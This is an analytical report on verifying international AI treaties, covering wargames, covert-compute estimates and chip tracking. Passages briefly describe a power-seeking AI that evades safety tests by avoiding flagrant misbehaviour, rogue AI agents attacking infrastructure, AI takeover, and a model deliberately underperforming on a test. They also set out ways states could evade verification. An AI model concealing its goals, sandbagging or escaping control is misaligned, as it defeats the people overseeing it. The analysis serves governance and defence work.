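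The asymmetry is clearer with some invented numbers. Suppose that safe advanced AI is worth 100 points and the winner of a race gets them all. The United States has a 90% chance of beating China, but there is a chance *q* that the AIs take over and nobody gets anything. Racing is then worth 90 × (1 − *q*) points to the United States and 10 × (1 − *q*) to China. If a pause removes the danger, the two can divide the full 100 points.

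If *q* is 30 per cent, the United States needs at least 63 points to prefer a deal, and China needs 7. An American government that proposes the pause can therefore offer China very little. A Chinese government that refuses to live under American dominance might insist on 25 points, but a deal is still possible because 63 and 25 add up to less than 100. An American government that ignores the danger treats *q* as zero and wants 90 points, which leaves only 10 for China. If China insists on 25, a deal is possible only if Washington puts the danger at one in six or higher.

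Verification affects this bargain before anyone signs. If a covert programme has a chance *c* of ruining the pause and leaving everyone with nothing, the two governments have only 100 × (1 − *c*) expected points to divide. With *q* at 30 per cent they need 88 between them, so they will sign only if they think *c* is 12 per cent or less. A government that wants a treaty but has less bargaining power therefore has particular reason to make its own compliance easy to check.

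The games are weak evidence about bargaining. "Optimal China" began about nine months before superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, so China had little time. Another person at the game thought China could have pressed for a deal earlier and more boldly, and wanted to try again. The AI's goals came from a random draw, which made it very power-seeking within some ethical limits. An AI with different goals might have let the humans survive without a treaty.

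The first game is even weaker evidence about verification. The participant reports that the pause succeeded, but describes no covert programme and no inspections. If nobody tried to cheat, the pause would have appeared to work under any verification regime, or without one. The game resembled the plan in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that its writers offer as a recommendation, not a prediction. In *Plan A*, a list of research still to do, the AI Futures Project acknowledges that many of its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it remains substantially uncertain.

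In "Optimal China", American companies tested their AI for safety but missed that its goals were dangerous, because they looked mainly for flagrant misbehaviour, which this AI would have avoided anyway. Treaty inspectors could make a similar mistake if they looked only for one enormous training run.

Missiles also destroyed data centres holding much of the world's compute, so each month's output of new chips from Taiwan became a larger share of what was left. Hidden chips would become a larger share in the same way. The country in the earlier example has 970,000 H100e at declared sites and 30,000 unaccounted for. If an attack destroyed four-fifths of the declared chips, the missing ones would rise from 3 per cent of the country's compute to about 13 per cent. A state that expects a failed treaty to end in strikes on data centres therefore has a reason to leave some chips undeclared, even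 if it has no plans for a forbidden model.

### How a Chinese signatory might fail to comply

*A Narrow Path* is a treaty proposal from the campaign group ControlAI. Its first phase is a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful AI models. States would also ban AI that improves other AI, and would require licences for models above a certain size. Regulators with some independence from politicians would enforce the rules in each country. At an Apart Research red-teaming event, one participant wrote an analysis of how this might fail in China. The same person devised every attack and every defence.

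The reviewer begins with China's regulators, who answer to the state and the Communist Party and may give way when powerful officials or companies object. In the reviewer's example, a regulator first tolerates some under-reporting of a training run, then a test on which a model deliberately performs badly. Eventually a laboratory is close to building a forbidden system, and the regulator either has not noticed or is helping.

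Local government is the next weak point, and the reviewer cites a real precedent. During China's campaign against air pollution from 2013 to 2017, officials in Hebei and Shandong protected local industry by under-reporting emissions and disabling monitors. This changed only when Beijing sent its own inspection teams, which bypassed the local authorities. A province could likewise protect an AI laboratory because it brings investment and prestige. Foreign inspectors who relied on provincial records would then receive false ones, even if the national government wanted to comply.

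The reviewer also expects laboratories to exploit the way the treaty measures size. A company might train several pieces of a model, each below the licensing threshold, and merge them after an audit. Under the imaginary treaty's limit of 10²⁶ operations, four runs of 9 × 10²⁵ would each be lawful, but together they would use 3.6 times the limit. The reviewer offers no evidence that the merged pieces would be far more capable. Negotiators could close the loophole by counting all the compute used for a finished system, but inspectors would then have to trace where each piece came from, which is harder than measuring one run.

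Finally, the national government might change its mind. China struggles to make advanced chips in quantity, so it has reason to protect its access to foreign ones. As it becomes self-sufficient, it would have less to lose by breaking the treaty. The reviewer notes that the United States is already in this position, and suggests that Washington and the leading American laboratories may currently be a bigger obstacle to AI governance than China.

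The reviewer, who lived through the pollution campaign, expects both companies and local officials to evade the rules. This is a useful corrective to Intelligence Rising, in which Chinese companies were obedient. One analyst's judgement cannot show how common evasion would be, but the pollution case is firmer evidence than a role-play because real officials falsified records and inspectors from outside the province made a difference.

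The reviewer suggests worrying less about whether Chinese regulators are independent and more about whether they are competent and whether outsiders can check their work. The model is China's civil nuclear industry, where the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects facilities alongside Chinese bodies that sit within Party-led ministries. The reviewer also suggests that a treaty organisation offer equipment and training, as a polite way of getting observers close to local officials. The nuclear comparison is limited because China is an acknowledged nuclear power and has no need to hide a bomb programme from those inspectors. Inspectors under an AI treaty would be looking for what a cheating government most wanted to hide.

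### Students negotiate over inspections

Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests there may be more room for cooperation on AI and nuclear weapons than on other AI questions or other nuclear ones. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 with no successor.

*Students Learn Valuable Diplomacy Lessons In Arms Control Simulation* (Erath, 2026) describes an exercise at American University on 27 April 2026, in which students tried to finish a draft treaty on AI in the command of nuclear weapons. Five teams represented the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, and were given national positions and limits on what they could concede. All five agreed in general terms that humans should make any decision to use the weapons, but the treaty was still unfinished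 after two and a half hours. Most participants doubted that more time would have been enough to finish it.

Verification was the hardest issue. The draft let each state choose from a menu of ways to assure the others that it was complying. Some teams liked this flexibility, while others thought it left too much room for cheating. The American team had instructions to seek strict verification, because Congress would expect it, and also to protect American companies from foreign inspection. China wanted to tie the treaty to promises not to use nuclear weapons first. A late compromise that would have required every state to use several methods, while leaving it some choice of which ones, attracted interest but not consensus.

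That compromise would have been weaker than it sounds, because who chooses the methods can matter more than how many the treaty requires. If only one of five methods on a menu would expose a computer system that can launch missiles without a human decision, a state with such a system can avoid that method even if the treaty requires it to use four. In general, if *k* of the *M* methods on a menu would expose a breach, a state that chooses its own methods can escape detection whenever the treaty requires *M* − *k* or fewer. If the other parties instead picked two of the five at random, they would include the right one 40 per cent of the time. In the first calculation above, an 11 per cent chance of discovery was enough to deter cheating.

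Erath, who wrote this account, also chaired the talks, and the organisers designed the simulation to mirror negotiations that run into difficulty over verification, so it is unsurprising that this one did. The more informative result is that the American team's own instructions conflicted. Several participants thought they could have agreed fairly easily without their governments, and in several cases a team's hardest negotiation was with its own government.

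The 1963 test-ban talks are a real parallel because they also stalled over inspections. Daley (2026) recalls in the War on the Rocks article *Proving the Negative* that Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year while Washington asked for seven. Inspections mattered because seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government could accept, not technical calculations. The treaty the two sides signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the kind that needed intrusive inspection.

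The same could happen with AI. States might agree only on the parts they can check from a distance, and a covert programme would be in the parts they left out. The students never reached a treaty that anyone could break, so their exercise offers no evidence on whether such a programme would follow.

### Deciding without knowing who is responsible

RAND, an American research organisation, runs the Day After AGI exercises, which begin once a crisis is under way. They involve no treaty, but they put players in a situation that a treaty partner might face after a suspicious discovery. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of one scenario, Robot Insurgency. The four runs had 50 players, 17 of them current or former US government officials and the rest analysts. The players acted as senior members of the National Security Council advising the president.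 No team played China or any other adversary.

The story had two fixed turns. In the first, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who had launched it. In the second, set a week later, the players learned that AI agents under nobody's control were responsible, and had to reconsider their recommendations.

In the first turn, the players' preferred response depended on whom they suspected. They would have treated a Chinese attack as an act of war and moved to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they would have needed to cooperate quickly with Beijing to lock down networks. The players considered these responses mutually exclusive, since the United States could hardly mobilise against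 China while working closely with it. Not knowing whether more attacks would follow pushed them towards more aggressive action.

They also looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, which they called "no-regret" options. These included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised.

An inspector who found an undeclared data centre could create a similar problem, because it might belong to the Chinese government or to a company deceiving the government. The obvious response to a deceptive company is to tell Beijing and ask for help, but if the government owned the data centre, this would warn it and give it time to move the chips. Smith and colleagues did not test this situation, and a possible treaty violation is less urgent than an attack that has killed people. Still, their players found it hard to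 choose a response before they knew who was responsible, and governments would have the same difficulty if verification detected a breach but did not identify who committed it.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), a separate report in the series, describes six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots, which came closer to the subject of a covert programme. American intelligence reported that China had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, an American company claimed to have crossed the AGI threshold and asked for government support. Players had to judge whether the technical claims behind the intelligence and the company's announcement were true. Those who worried most about falling behind wanted to counter China's progress or accelerate America's, while those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some of the American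 lead for an understanding with China. No team played China, so the exercise could not show whether Beijing would have accepted such an understanding or kept to it.

### Did anyone play the inspector?

| Exercise | Agreement | Could players cheat in secret? | Nearest thing to an inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising | Treaties in a few of 43 games | Yes | The facilitator's estimate of how easy cheating would be |
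| AI Futures exercise, determined United States | A pause | The participant describes no attempt | None described |
| AI Futures exercise, determined China | None | There was no treaty to break | Companies testing their own AI |
| Review of *A Narrow Path* | A proposal on paper | Only in the reviewer's examples | Beijing's pollution inspectors, as a precedent |
| Student negotiation | An unfinished draft | No | Negotiators arguing over inspection methods |
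| RAND, both scenarios | None | No | American officials judging intelligence and claims |

No player in these exercises had to choose where to make a limited number of visits and then decide whether the evidence justified an accusation, so players with something to hide never had to outwit such an inspector. Either a facilitator judged the chance of discovery, on which the earlier calculations depend, or the exercise left it out.

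Two newer projects could fill part of the gap. ITU's *Testing AI Governance Before Deployment* (2026), which announces a July session, presents a method from Auracelle AI Governance Labs and Bath Spa University for testing whether a treaty clause holds up when players attack it. It doesn't report any results. The organisers contend that nothing equivalent existed for governance rules. That overlooks Intelligence Rising, whose players were already breaking treaties, although its designers did not set out to test particular clauses.

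The other project would test equipment. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* proposes having skilled attackers try to defeat verification devices, then publishing which claims about the devices hold up. This could provide a kind of evidence about the chance of discovery that no role-play has produced. The company concedes that the system is not good enough for a treaty. It would start with two servers, nobody has worked out how to extend it to a hundred thousand chips, and it cannot check chips that a state has not declared.

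An exercise with an inspector would also have to settle whom the inspector works for. AMC Insights (2026), a blog from Uppsala University, distinguishes three arrangements in past agreements. Most often the parties inspected each other. In other cases they set up a new organisation under the treaty or used an existing one. The choice would change how people play. An inspector from an international body may want the treaty to survive and hesitate to report a doubtful finding. An inspector from a rival state may want to learn its secrets, or may want an excuse to leave the treaty. The American students' instructions included a version of this conflict, but the students never had to carry out or receive an inspection.

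## How much computing power a secret programme could hide

None of these exercises gave players a realistic stock of chips to hide. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario the AI Futures Project released in July 2026, supplies one by estimating how much compute China could keep out of a joint agreement. It also estimates how far China would get with that compute. The scenario cannot show what a real opponent would do, but its numbers are explicit enough for other people to rework.

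### A deal between governments that expect cheating

In the story, AI companies would have created superintelligence in 2030 without intervention. The authors believe that people can slow its arrival but not prevent it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), and in Plan A the United States and China delay it until 2040. Neither government trusts the other, so the deal has to work even if each side cheats as much as it can. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones, and move them into data centres that both can audit. After a halt of about six months in 2029, companies resume training under a limit on capability, which the governments raise together.

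Scott Alexander, who wrote a small part of Plan A, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the plan portrays the American government as making only good choices, while other governments behave as they naturally would and cheat when they have reason to. The estimates of hidden compute therefore assume competent American officials. The players in Intelligence Rising rarely gave priority to audits, so they would not have met that standard.

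A supplement to Plan A considers the case of China starting to divert chips a year before the deal. If both sides are competent, the AI Futures Project expects China to obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute (80 per cent interval) without giving Washington unambiguous evidence of a violation. The median estimate is about 1.5 million H100e, which does not account for the chance that the chips are found later.

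### Small shares of a very large stock

One branch of the story follows a covert project with computing power equal to about 500,000 H100 chips (H100e). At the start of 2029 the world has about 200 million H100e, and companies use roughly half of them for AI research and development. The project has 0.25 per cent of the world's compute, and lawful research has 200 times as much as the project.

The project could still train very large models. Assume, as before, that each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, about 40 per cent of its top speed. Together the hidden chips perform

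500,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ = 2 × 10²⁰ operations per second,

so a run at the imaginary treaty's limit of 10²⁶ operations takes 500,000 seconds, or 5.8 days. The next table repeats the calculation for the ends of the authors' interval and for their median.

| Estimate | Share of 200 million H100e | Hidden H100e | Days to perform 10²⁶ operations | Largest run in 100 days, compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
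| Low end | 0.1% | 200,000 | 14.5 | 7 times |
| The story's branch | 0.25% | 500,000 | 5.8 | 17 times |
| Median | 0.75% | 1,500,000 | 1.9 | 52 times |
| High end | 1.4% | 2,800,000 | 1.0 | 97 times |

These times depend on the assumed speed of each chip. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* calculates that 27 million H100e could perform about 3 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days, which implies roughly three times that speed. At that rate, the story's project would reach the limit in less than two days. Chips spread across several sites might be slower.

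A covert programme needs about 29,000 chips for a 100-day run at the limit, which is 0.014 per cent of the world's 200 million. To rule out such a run, inspectors would have to account for more than 99.98 per cent of those chips. Alexander reports that Plan A's methods would track down 98.5 per cent. The remaining 1.5 per cent is 3 million chips, about a hundred times as many as the run requires.

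The supplement's percentages are shares of the world's compute, of which China has little, although Alexander writes that Washington could be confident of having at least 98.5 per cent of China's chips under audit. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique of the plan, Tom Davidson gives China's share before the deal as 8 per cent, which would be 16 million of the 200 million. The story's hidden project would then equal 3 per cent of China's stock, the median estimate 9 per cent, and the high end more than a sixth. Some of the diverted chips might come from outside China, but if most came from within it, American inspectors with good records would be looking for a fairly large discrepancy.

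The comparison is less reassuring for China, because the United States starts with about 80 per cent of the world's compute, or 160 million H100e. If it hid 3 per cent of that, it would have about 5 million chips, ten times as many as the Chinese project. The branch about cheating covers only China because the American government in the story keeps its word. A Chinese negotiator would have no reason to assume that it would.

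### Why half a million chips would take more than a decade

A covert project that can reach 10²⁶ operations within a week would not necessarily be dangerous right away, since by 2029 the story's leading companies are far beyond models of that size. To get from there to superintelligence, the project would have to repeat the research those companies were about to do, with much less compute.

*How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* estimates that the last stretch of progress towards superintelligence would take about six times as long if a company had a tenth as much compute to test ideas for better software, to run AI systems that act as researchers, and to train its final models. The 80 per cent interval is 3.5 to 8 times. The slowdown is less than tenfold, presumably because a project with less compute would drop its least promising experiments first.

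Suppose that every further tenfold cut has the same effect. A project with *K* times less compute then takes *K*ᵃ times as long, where *a* = log₁₀ 6, or about 0.78. Under *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a commentary on the plan, a member of its team told a reader that a covert project would have about 30 times less compute than the leading companies had before the deal. This gives

30^0.78 ≈ 14,

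so one year of the leaders' work would take the project 14 years. With the ends of the interval, it would take 6 years or 22.

The deal takes full effect early in 2030, and in the version of the story where companies keep racing, they reach superintelligence in 2031, so a year is about the right amount of work to multiply. A reader of the AI Futures Project's launch post was baffled that the covert project seemed to need until about 2043 to match the best human experts and until 2044 to reach superintelligence. The simple formula also gives 2044. Some of that agreement is luck, since the AI Futures Project's model includes more than compute, but the formula shows why the group expects such a long delay.

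The result depends heavily on the size of the hidden stock. If the project with 500,000 H100e is the one that has a thirtieth of a leading company's computing power, the company has 15 million. A project with the median 1.5 million would then have a tenth of the company's computing power, and could do the year's work in six years, finishing in 2036. With 2.8 million, the high end, it would need less than four years. "More than a decade" therefore fits the project in the story better than the authors' whole range of estimates.

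The same team member estimated a chance of around 10 per cent that a covert project would match top human experts before 2040 without being detected, and about 50 per cent that the deal would collapse or seriously weaken by then. On these estimates, a treaty organisation should worry more about the parties' commitment than about a hidden laboratory. But the two risks are connected, because discovering a hidden laboratory could cause a treaty to collapse.

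### Leaked algorithms and stolen models

The slow pace also depends on what the project can learn from everyone else. Plan A would require companies to publish nearly all their AI research, and *AI 2040 transparency plan*, another of its supplements, estimates that about 67 per cent of algorithmic progress would then leak to covert projects. The figure would be 47 per cent if auditors and researchers worked inside a secure area and released only edited reports, and 14 per cent if nobody inside could leave or communicate with the outside. The authors call these estimates very rough and would like security experts to make their own.

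They accept the leaks because they think bad regulation is more dangerous than covert projects. Publishing research lets outside scientists find mistakes in a company's argument that its AI is safe. They also doubt that anyone could keep algorithms from a determined state, since researchers can carry the ideas out in their heads. Their main defence is to have fewer new algorithms to leak, so the two governments would steer companies towards improving AI with more chips, which a covert project cannot copy, and towards methods that work only on a very large scale.

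A rough calculation shows how much depends on this. Let better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of *r* each year, and let a fraction *f* of that progress leak. The leaks alone make up for a 30-fold shortage of compute after

*t* = log 30 ÷ (*f* × log *r*) years.

| Yearly gain from algorithms, *r* | 67% leaks | 47% leaks | 14% leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, the rate assumed in the first section | 5 years | 7 years | 22 years |
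| 1.7, half that pace | 9 years | 13 years | 44 years |
| 1.2 | 28 years | 40 years | 133 years |

After that time, the covert project could do what a leading company could have done with all its chips when the deal began. It would get there sooner if it also made its own discoveries. So if research were fully published, governments would have to slow algorithmic progress to well below half its assumed pace to hold a covert project back for much more than a decade.

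One commenter on the launch post doubted that regulators could do more than halve the pace. The commenter imagined an Indian company publishing a vague paper about a training method that makes its model more pleasant to use and slightly smarter. While American officials write to their Indian counterparts, companies in Europe and the United States copy the method, and no single step seems worth a diplomatic crisis. The plan's supporters could answer that publication discourages this kind of research, because a company cannot keep the profits from an idea that its competitors see immediately. But another commenter reported that one of the authors had conceded in a podcast interview that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation rather than transparency.

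Stolen weights would be worse than leaked algorithms, because the project could skip the research and start from a finished model. Plan A would limit the information leaving research data centres to about one megabyte per second. At that speed a thief could copy about 32 terabytes a year, so the two-terabyte model from the first section would take 23 days if the thief could use the whole connection. Alexander says that copying a model out over the network would take decades, but this is true only of models that fill several hundred terabytes. The plan would also put a copy of everything that leaves into a public database, so the thief would have to disguise the weights as something else. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that the plan relies on governments eventually agreeing whether they can prevent such theft. It also wants better ways to limit what a project could gain by distillation,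 which means training a new model on the answers of a stronger one.

The starting date matters just as much. If the deal had come six months before superintelligence instead of a year, the covert project would need 7 years instead of 14 by the same formula. If it had come two years before, the project would need 28 years. Even a better-equipped project, with 1.5 million H100e, would then need 12 years.

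### Could a better algorithm make the hidden chips enough?

All these delays assume that AI progress will keep needing a lot of compute. A reader of the plan's research agenda pointed out that, by one common estimate, a human brain performs the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ operations per second. The median hidden stock could match at least 1.5 million brains at full speed. If somebody discovered a way for AI to learn as efficiently as a brain does, a covert project would already have plenty of hardware.

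The team member who gave the 10 per cent estimate replied that sudden discoveries of this kind, which work with far less compute than the leading companies use, have been rare. People have long thought about brain-like designs without success, which suggests the problem is hard. The team member would worry more if Plan A greatly increased the effort spent on the search.

Permitted research might lead to a dangerous algorithm that a covert project could use. In the story, by the mid-2030s there are millions or even billions of AI systems that equal the best human experts, and many of them research how to make AI safe. Regulators would forbid them to look for dangerous algorithms, but they could still find one by accident, and if the result were published, the covert project would see it as soon as anyone else. The historical record is still evidence that a discovery in any given year is unlikely,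 but it comes from a time when the researchers were human and there were far fewer of them.

Alexander gives the gradual version of this problem as one of three reasons to finish the deal's work within a decade or two. If training a dangerous model eventually takes only the hardware of a university department, any country could hide enough of it, and no agreement could work without trust. The treaty in the first section had the same weakness, since its figure of 290,000 chips fell to 3,600 in four years.

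### The lawful chips

Plan A's main protection against hidden chips is to have vastly more chips in the open. The world's compute grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, from 200 million H100e to 20 billion, and about another hundredfold by 2040, to 2 trillion. The hidden 500,000 H100e would be one part in 40,000 of the total in 2033 and one part in 4 million in 2040. This growth makes the covert project's success less decisive, because a hidden AI somewhat cleverer than the lawful ones would face enormous numbers of them, but it doesn't slow the project's own research.

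Davidson objects that the chips Plan A allows are themselves a danger. If the deal fails, companies and governments can turn all the new compute to the forbidden research and use every published algorithm that regulators have banned. He assumes that each tenfold increase in compute makes the final surge of progress about five times faster. A surge that would have lasted a year in 2030 would then last about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

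The last figure is probably too extreme. As a reader of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* replied, some steps, such as waiting a week for an experiment to produce a result, take the same time however many chips a project has. Suppose such waiting takes up a tenth of the original year, or 36.5 days. Speeding up the rest 25 times gives a total of 50 days, and speeding it up 600 times gives 37. Most of the difference between 2033 and 2040 disappears. But 37 days is still very little time for two governments to discover a breach, agree on what it means and respond.

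A government that redirects lawful chips also has less to conceal, because it can leave them where the inspectors counted them and disguise only their work. A covert project could also use both hidden and lawful chips. Another commenter on the launch post suggested that it could first build a superior model, then move it onto a few per cent of the lawful compute. In 2033, 1 per cent of the lawful stock would be 200 million H100e, or 400 times what the project had hidden.

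The AI Futures Project proposes to deter cheating with a threat it calls mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would put almost all its data centres in Mongolia, where China could destroy them, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also stop working unless the other country kept sending them coded permission. If either side caught the other cheating, it could withhold the permission and bomb the data centres.

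Forethought also published Davidson's doubts about this threat. Detection might take several days, by which time a fast project could have finished or copied its weights to safety. The cheat could prepare to defend the data centres, or secretly disable the controls on the chips. The injured party might also prefer not to retaliate. In Plan A, China has more than half as much compute as the United States by 2040. Both countries also keep reserve chips in storage, out of reach of the threat, and the American reserve is ten times the size of the Chinese one. If China punished an American breach and the United States responded in kind, only the reserves would remain, and China would fall from more than half of America's compute to a tenth of it.

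Davidson leans towards the opposite approach, in which governments stop the growth of compute and let software improve slowly. If this turned out badly, they could add chips later, whereas nobody would want to demolish data centres worth trillions of dollars if the other approach failed. He is unsure which approach is safer. The plan lists a version that limits compute as worth working out, partly because it would be easier to enforce.

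Advancing AI through software rather than chips would also make covert programmes matter more, because software leaks to them more easily than chips do. One commenter wanted to dismantle the chip industry altogether. A Plan A author replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that a covert project with 100,000 chips might gain a real advantage if everybody else had given up advanced computing, whereas it would gain little under Plan A. The commenter put the chance of spies finding such a project at more than 70 per cent, and thought that most of its chips would wear out in about five years without replacements.

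Destroying declared chips would also make the hidden chips a larger share of those left, as in the earlier example of strikes on data centres. Inspectors could use the accounts to detect the hidden chips only if they had a reliable count from before the destruction began.

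## Finding undeclared chips and data centres

A reliable count of the world's AI chips has to start at the factories. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes a supply chain that depends on very few companies. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Three companies make that memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

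### Counting at the factory

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a draft treaty that would cover this whole chain. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival. Monitors would track each new chip through fabrication, testing, packaging and assembly until its owner installed it at a declared site. Any plant the monitors could not track would have to stop making AI chips.

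The monitors would have a list of chips, and quantities they could compare between plants. Suppose each chip takes six stacks of memory. If the memory makers ship 6.06 million stacks and the packaging plant reports one million chips, 60,000 stacks are left over, enough for another 10,000 chips. The plant may have spoiled them, or someone may have used them to build undeclared chips. The draft deals with a similar doubt about finished chips by counting every broken one as working until inspectors certify its destruction.

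Most of the confidential information exposed would belong to companies. Monitors in plants that also make phone processors would learn what each customer had ordered and how much of the output failed testing. Many of these plants are in Taiwan and South Korea, so the United States and China would be asking others to open their factories. Taiwan is an especially awkward case because China claims it. Under the draft, Taiwan would declare itself bound by the treaty's principles and open to inspection.

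Factory monitoring has a precedent in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Inspectors could weigh, and sometimes X-ray, any vehicle large enough to carry a missile as it left certain plants. A briefcase can hold several AI chips, so monitors would have to track chips inside the plant as well as watch the gate. They would need access to do this, but no new technology.

The count would miss any chips made in a secret factory. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could currently hide a plant able to make leading chips, and that such a plant would in any case be easier to find than the data centres it supplied. China's own chip industry is a more immediate problem. It is still small but already makes some notable AI chips. If China kept monitors out of those plants, the count would miss the chips that worry the United States most.

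### Following chips to their buyers

Factory monitors cannot find chips that companies have already sold. For those, verifiers would start with several years of sales records from chip designers, server makers and distributors.

Public research suggests that such records are much better for finding out who bought a chip than for finding out where it is. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to the company that owns them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Epoch AI had identified the buildings that house about 3 million of the chips, or only 15 per cent, although it looked only for large sites.

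Smuggling makes the records less useful, because the seller's books may show a legitimate buyer in another country. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had probably already brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggest checking customs data for chip imports that far exceed what a region's declared data centres need. They point to the American government's Blue Lantern programme, which checks foreign buyers of defence equipment before and after shipment. Customs data would not show chips that a country made for itself.

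Complete sales records would expose a supplier's customers, including government agencies with classified projects. Scher and colleagues therefore propose letting foreign inspectors check samples of the records. They argue that even a classified project has probably bought its chips through a traceable seller at some point. This argument is more convincing for purchases made before anyone expected an audit than for those made in the year before a treaty, when a government planning to cheat would already be avoiding traceable sellers.

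### Registering the existing stock

Each government would also have to declare the chips on its territory. The MIRI draft covers any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Within 120 days, a government would submit a register of these chips' locations, types, connections and, where possible, serial numbers. It would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. The authorities would register groups of more than 10,000 chips on the first day and work down to groups of 100 by day 100. Scher and colleagues allow two years to track down the smallest groups.

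The threshold is so low because the draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the imaginary treaty's limit. Sixteen H100s would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations.

A register of chips would give a rival a list of targets, which worries armed forces. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, acknowledge this risk but consider it manageable. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, and a list of chips reveals much less than a list of what the chips are computing.

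Scher and Thiergart think a register could be running in less than a year. Its weakness is that the declaring government writes it, so verifiers would have to compare it with the factory and sales records.

### What a one per cent error hides

Suppose those records list 20 million chips worldwide, all H100s for simplicity, and 1 per cent of the entries are wrong because owners scrapped or resold chips without recording it. Inspectors will find 200,000 fewer chips than they expect, even though nobody has cheated.

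This innocent gap is big enough to hide almost seven 29,000-chip training runs at the imaginary treaty's limit.

The accounts would also be poor at exposing a single run. A state that diverts 29,000 chips raises the shortfall from 200,000 to 229,000, or from 1 per cent to 1.145 per cent. If inspectors know only that the honest error rate is between 0.5 and 1.5 per cent, any shortfall from 100,000 to 300,000 looks normal. In general, if there are *N* chips and the error rate is uncertain by *u* in either direction, a state can divert up to 2*uN* chips without raising suspicion. To expose a diversion of 29,000, inspectors would have to know the error rate to within 0.07 percentage points.

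One per cent may be too low, because the estimated number of H100s smuggled into China would by itself be between 0.5 and 5 per cent of 20 million.

The gap shrinks if monitors start tracking new chips early. Suppose the stock has doubled every year and records are wrong for only 0.1 per cent of the chips monitors have tracked from the factory.

| Factory tracking began | Chips with ordinary records | Chips tracked from the factory | Chips unaccounted for at signing |
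|---|---|---|---|
| At signing | 20 million | 0 | 200,000 |
| 1 year before | 10 million | 10 million | 110,000 |
| 2 years before | 5 million | 15 million | 65,000 |
| 4 years before | 1.25 million | 18.75 million | 31,000 |

With a four-year start, the number of missing chips is only slightly more than one forbidden run needs. If tracking began a year after signing, the stock would have doubled again and 400,000 chips would be missing. Governments that might want a treaty later therefore have a reason to track chips now, and Scher and Thiergart list this among the preparations that must begin early.

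Koopmanschap and Barten argue that once the parties control all new production, they need to search for hidden chips only when a state joins. That is true if the control is perfect, but at an error rate of 0.1 per cent, every 20 million new chips add another 20,000 to the number unaccounted for. However, AI chips usually last only a few years, so the ones missing at the start gradually matter less.

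### Checking that a chip is where its owner says

The simplest check is to pick chips at random by serial number and inspect them in person. Baker and colleagues make this one of their main defences against hidden computing, with a verifier confirming the owner and location of the sampled chips at any stage from manufacture until destruction.

Even a small sample can reveal that chips are missing. If a share *x* of the chips are missing, a sample of *n* chips will include at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − *x*)ⁿ. If a state has moved 29,000 of the 20 million chips, a sample of 2,100 has a 95 per cent chance of including one. But if another 1 per cent of chips are missing because of honest errors, the same sample would include about 21 of those and only about 3 that the state had moved, and investigators would have to trace all 24. Baker and colleagues concede that sampling may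 fail to distinguish small violations from noise, and that chips sold before tracking began are a particular difficulty.

These visits reveal fairly little, because an inspector only has to see the racks and read the labels. Cameras and seals can cover the time between visits, as they already do at nuclear sites, where the International Atomic Energy Agency operates more than 1,400 cameras.

A server could also estimate a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply, which the chip signs with a secret key stored in its hardware. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds of the message being sent must have come from less than 1,500 kilometres away. Using several servers in different places narrows down the area. The owner doesn't have to admit visitors and reveals only the chip's rough position. Because the position is rough, the method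 is better at showing that a chip has left the country than that it has moved across a city.

Anyone who extracts a chip's key can make a different device answer in its place. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could resist a determined state, and expect new chips with adequate security to take at least two years. They think it would be quicker to fit existing chips with a secure processor inside a tamper-proof case, which would take one to two years to develop and about another year to produce and install. A year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on secure mechanisms built into chips. Replacing insecure chips would be expensive. Baker and colleagues calculate that four million new H100s would cost $120 billion, at $30,000 each.

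### Watching power and construction from outside

Analysts can search satellite images for large cooling plants, waste heat, substations and power lines to list buildings that might hold many chips. This reveals little about the inspected state that was not already exposed. The watching state may give up more secrecy, because showing its evidence can reveal how good its satellites are.

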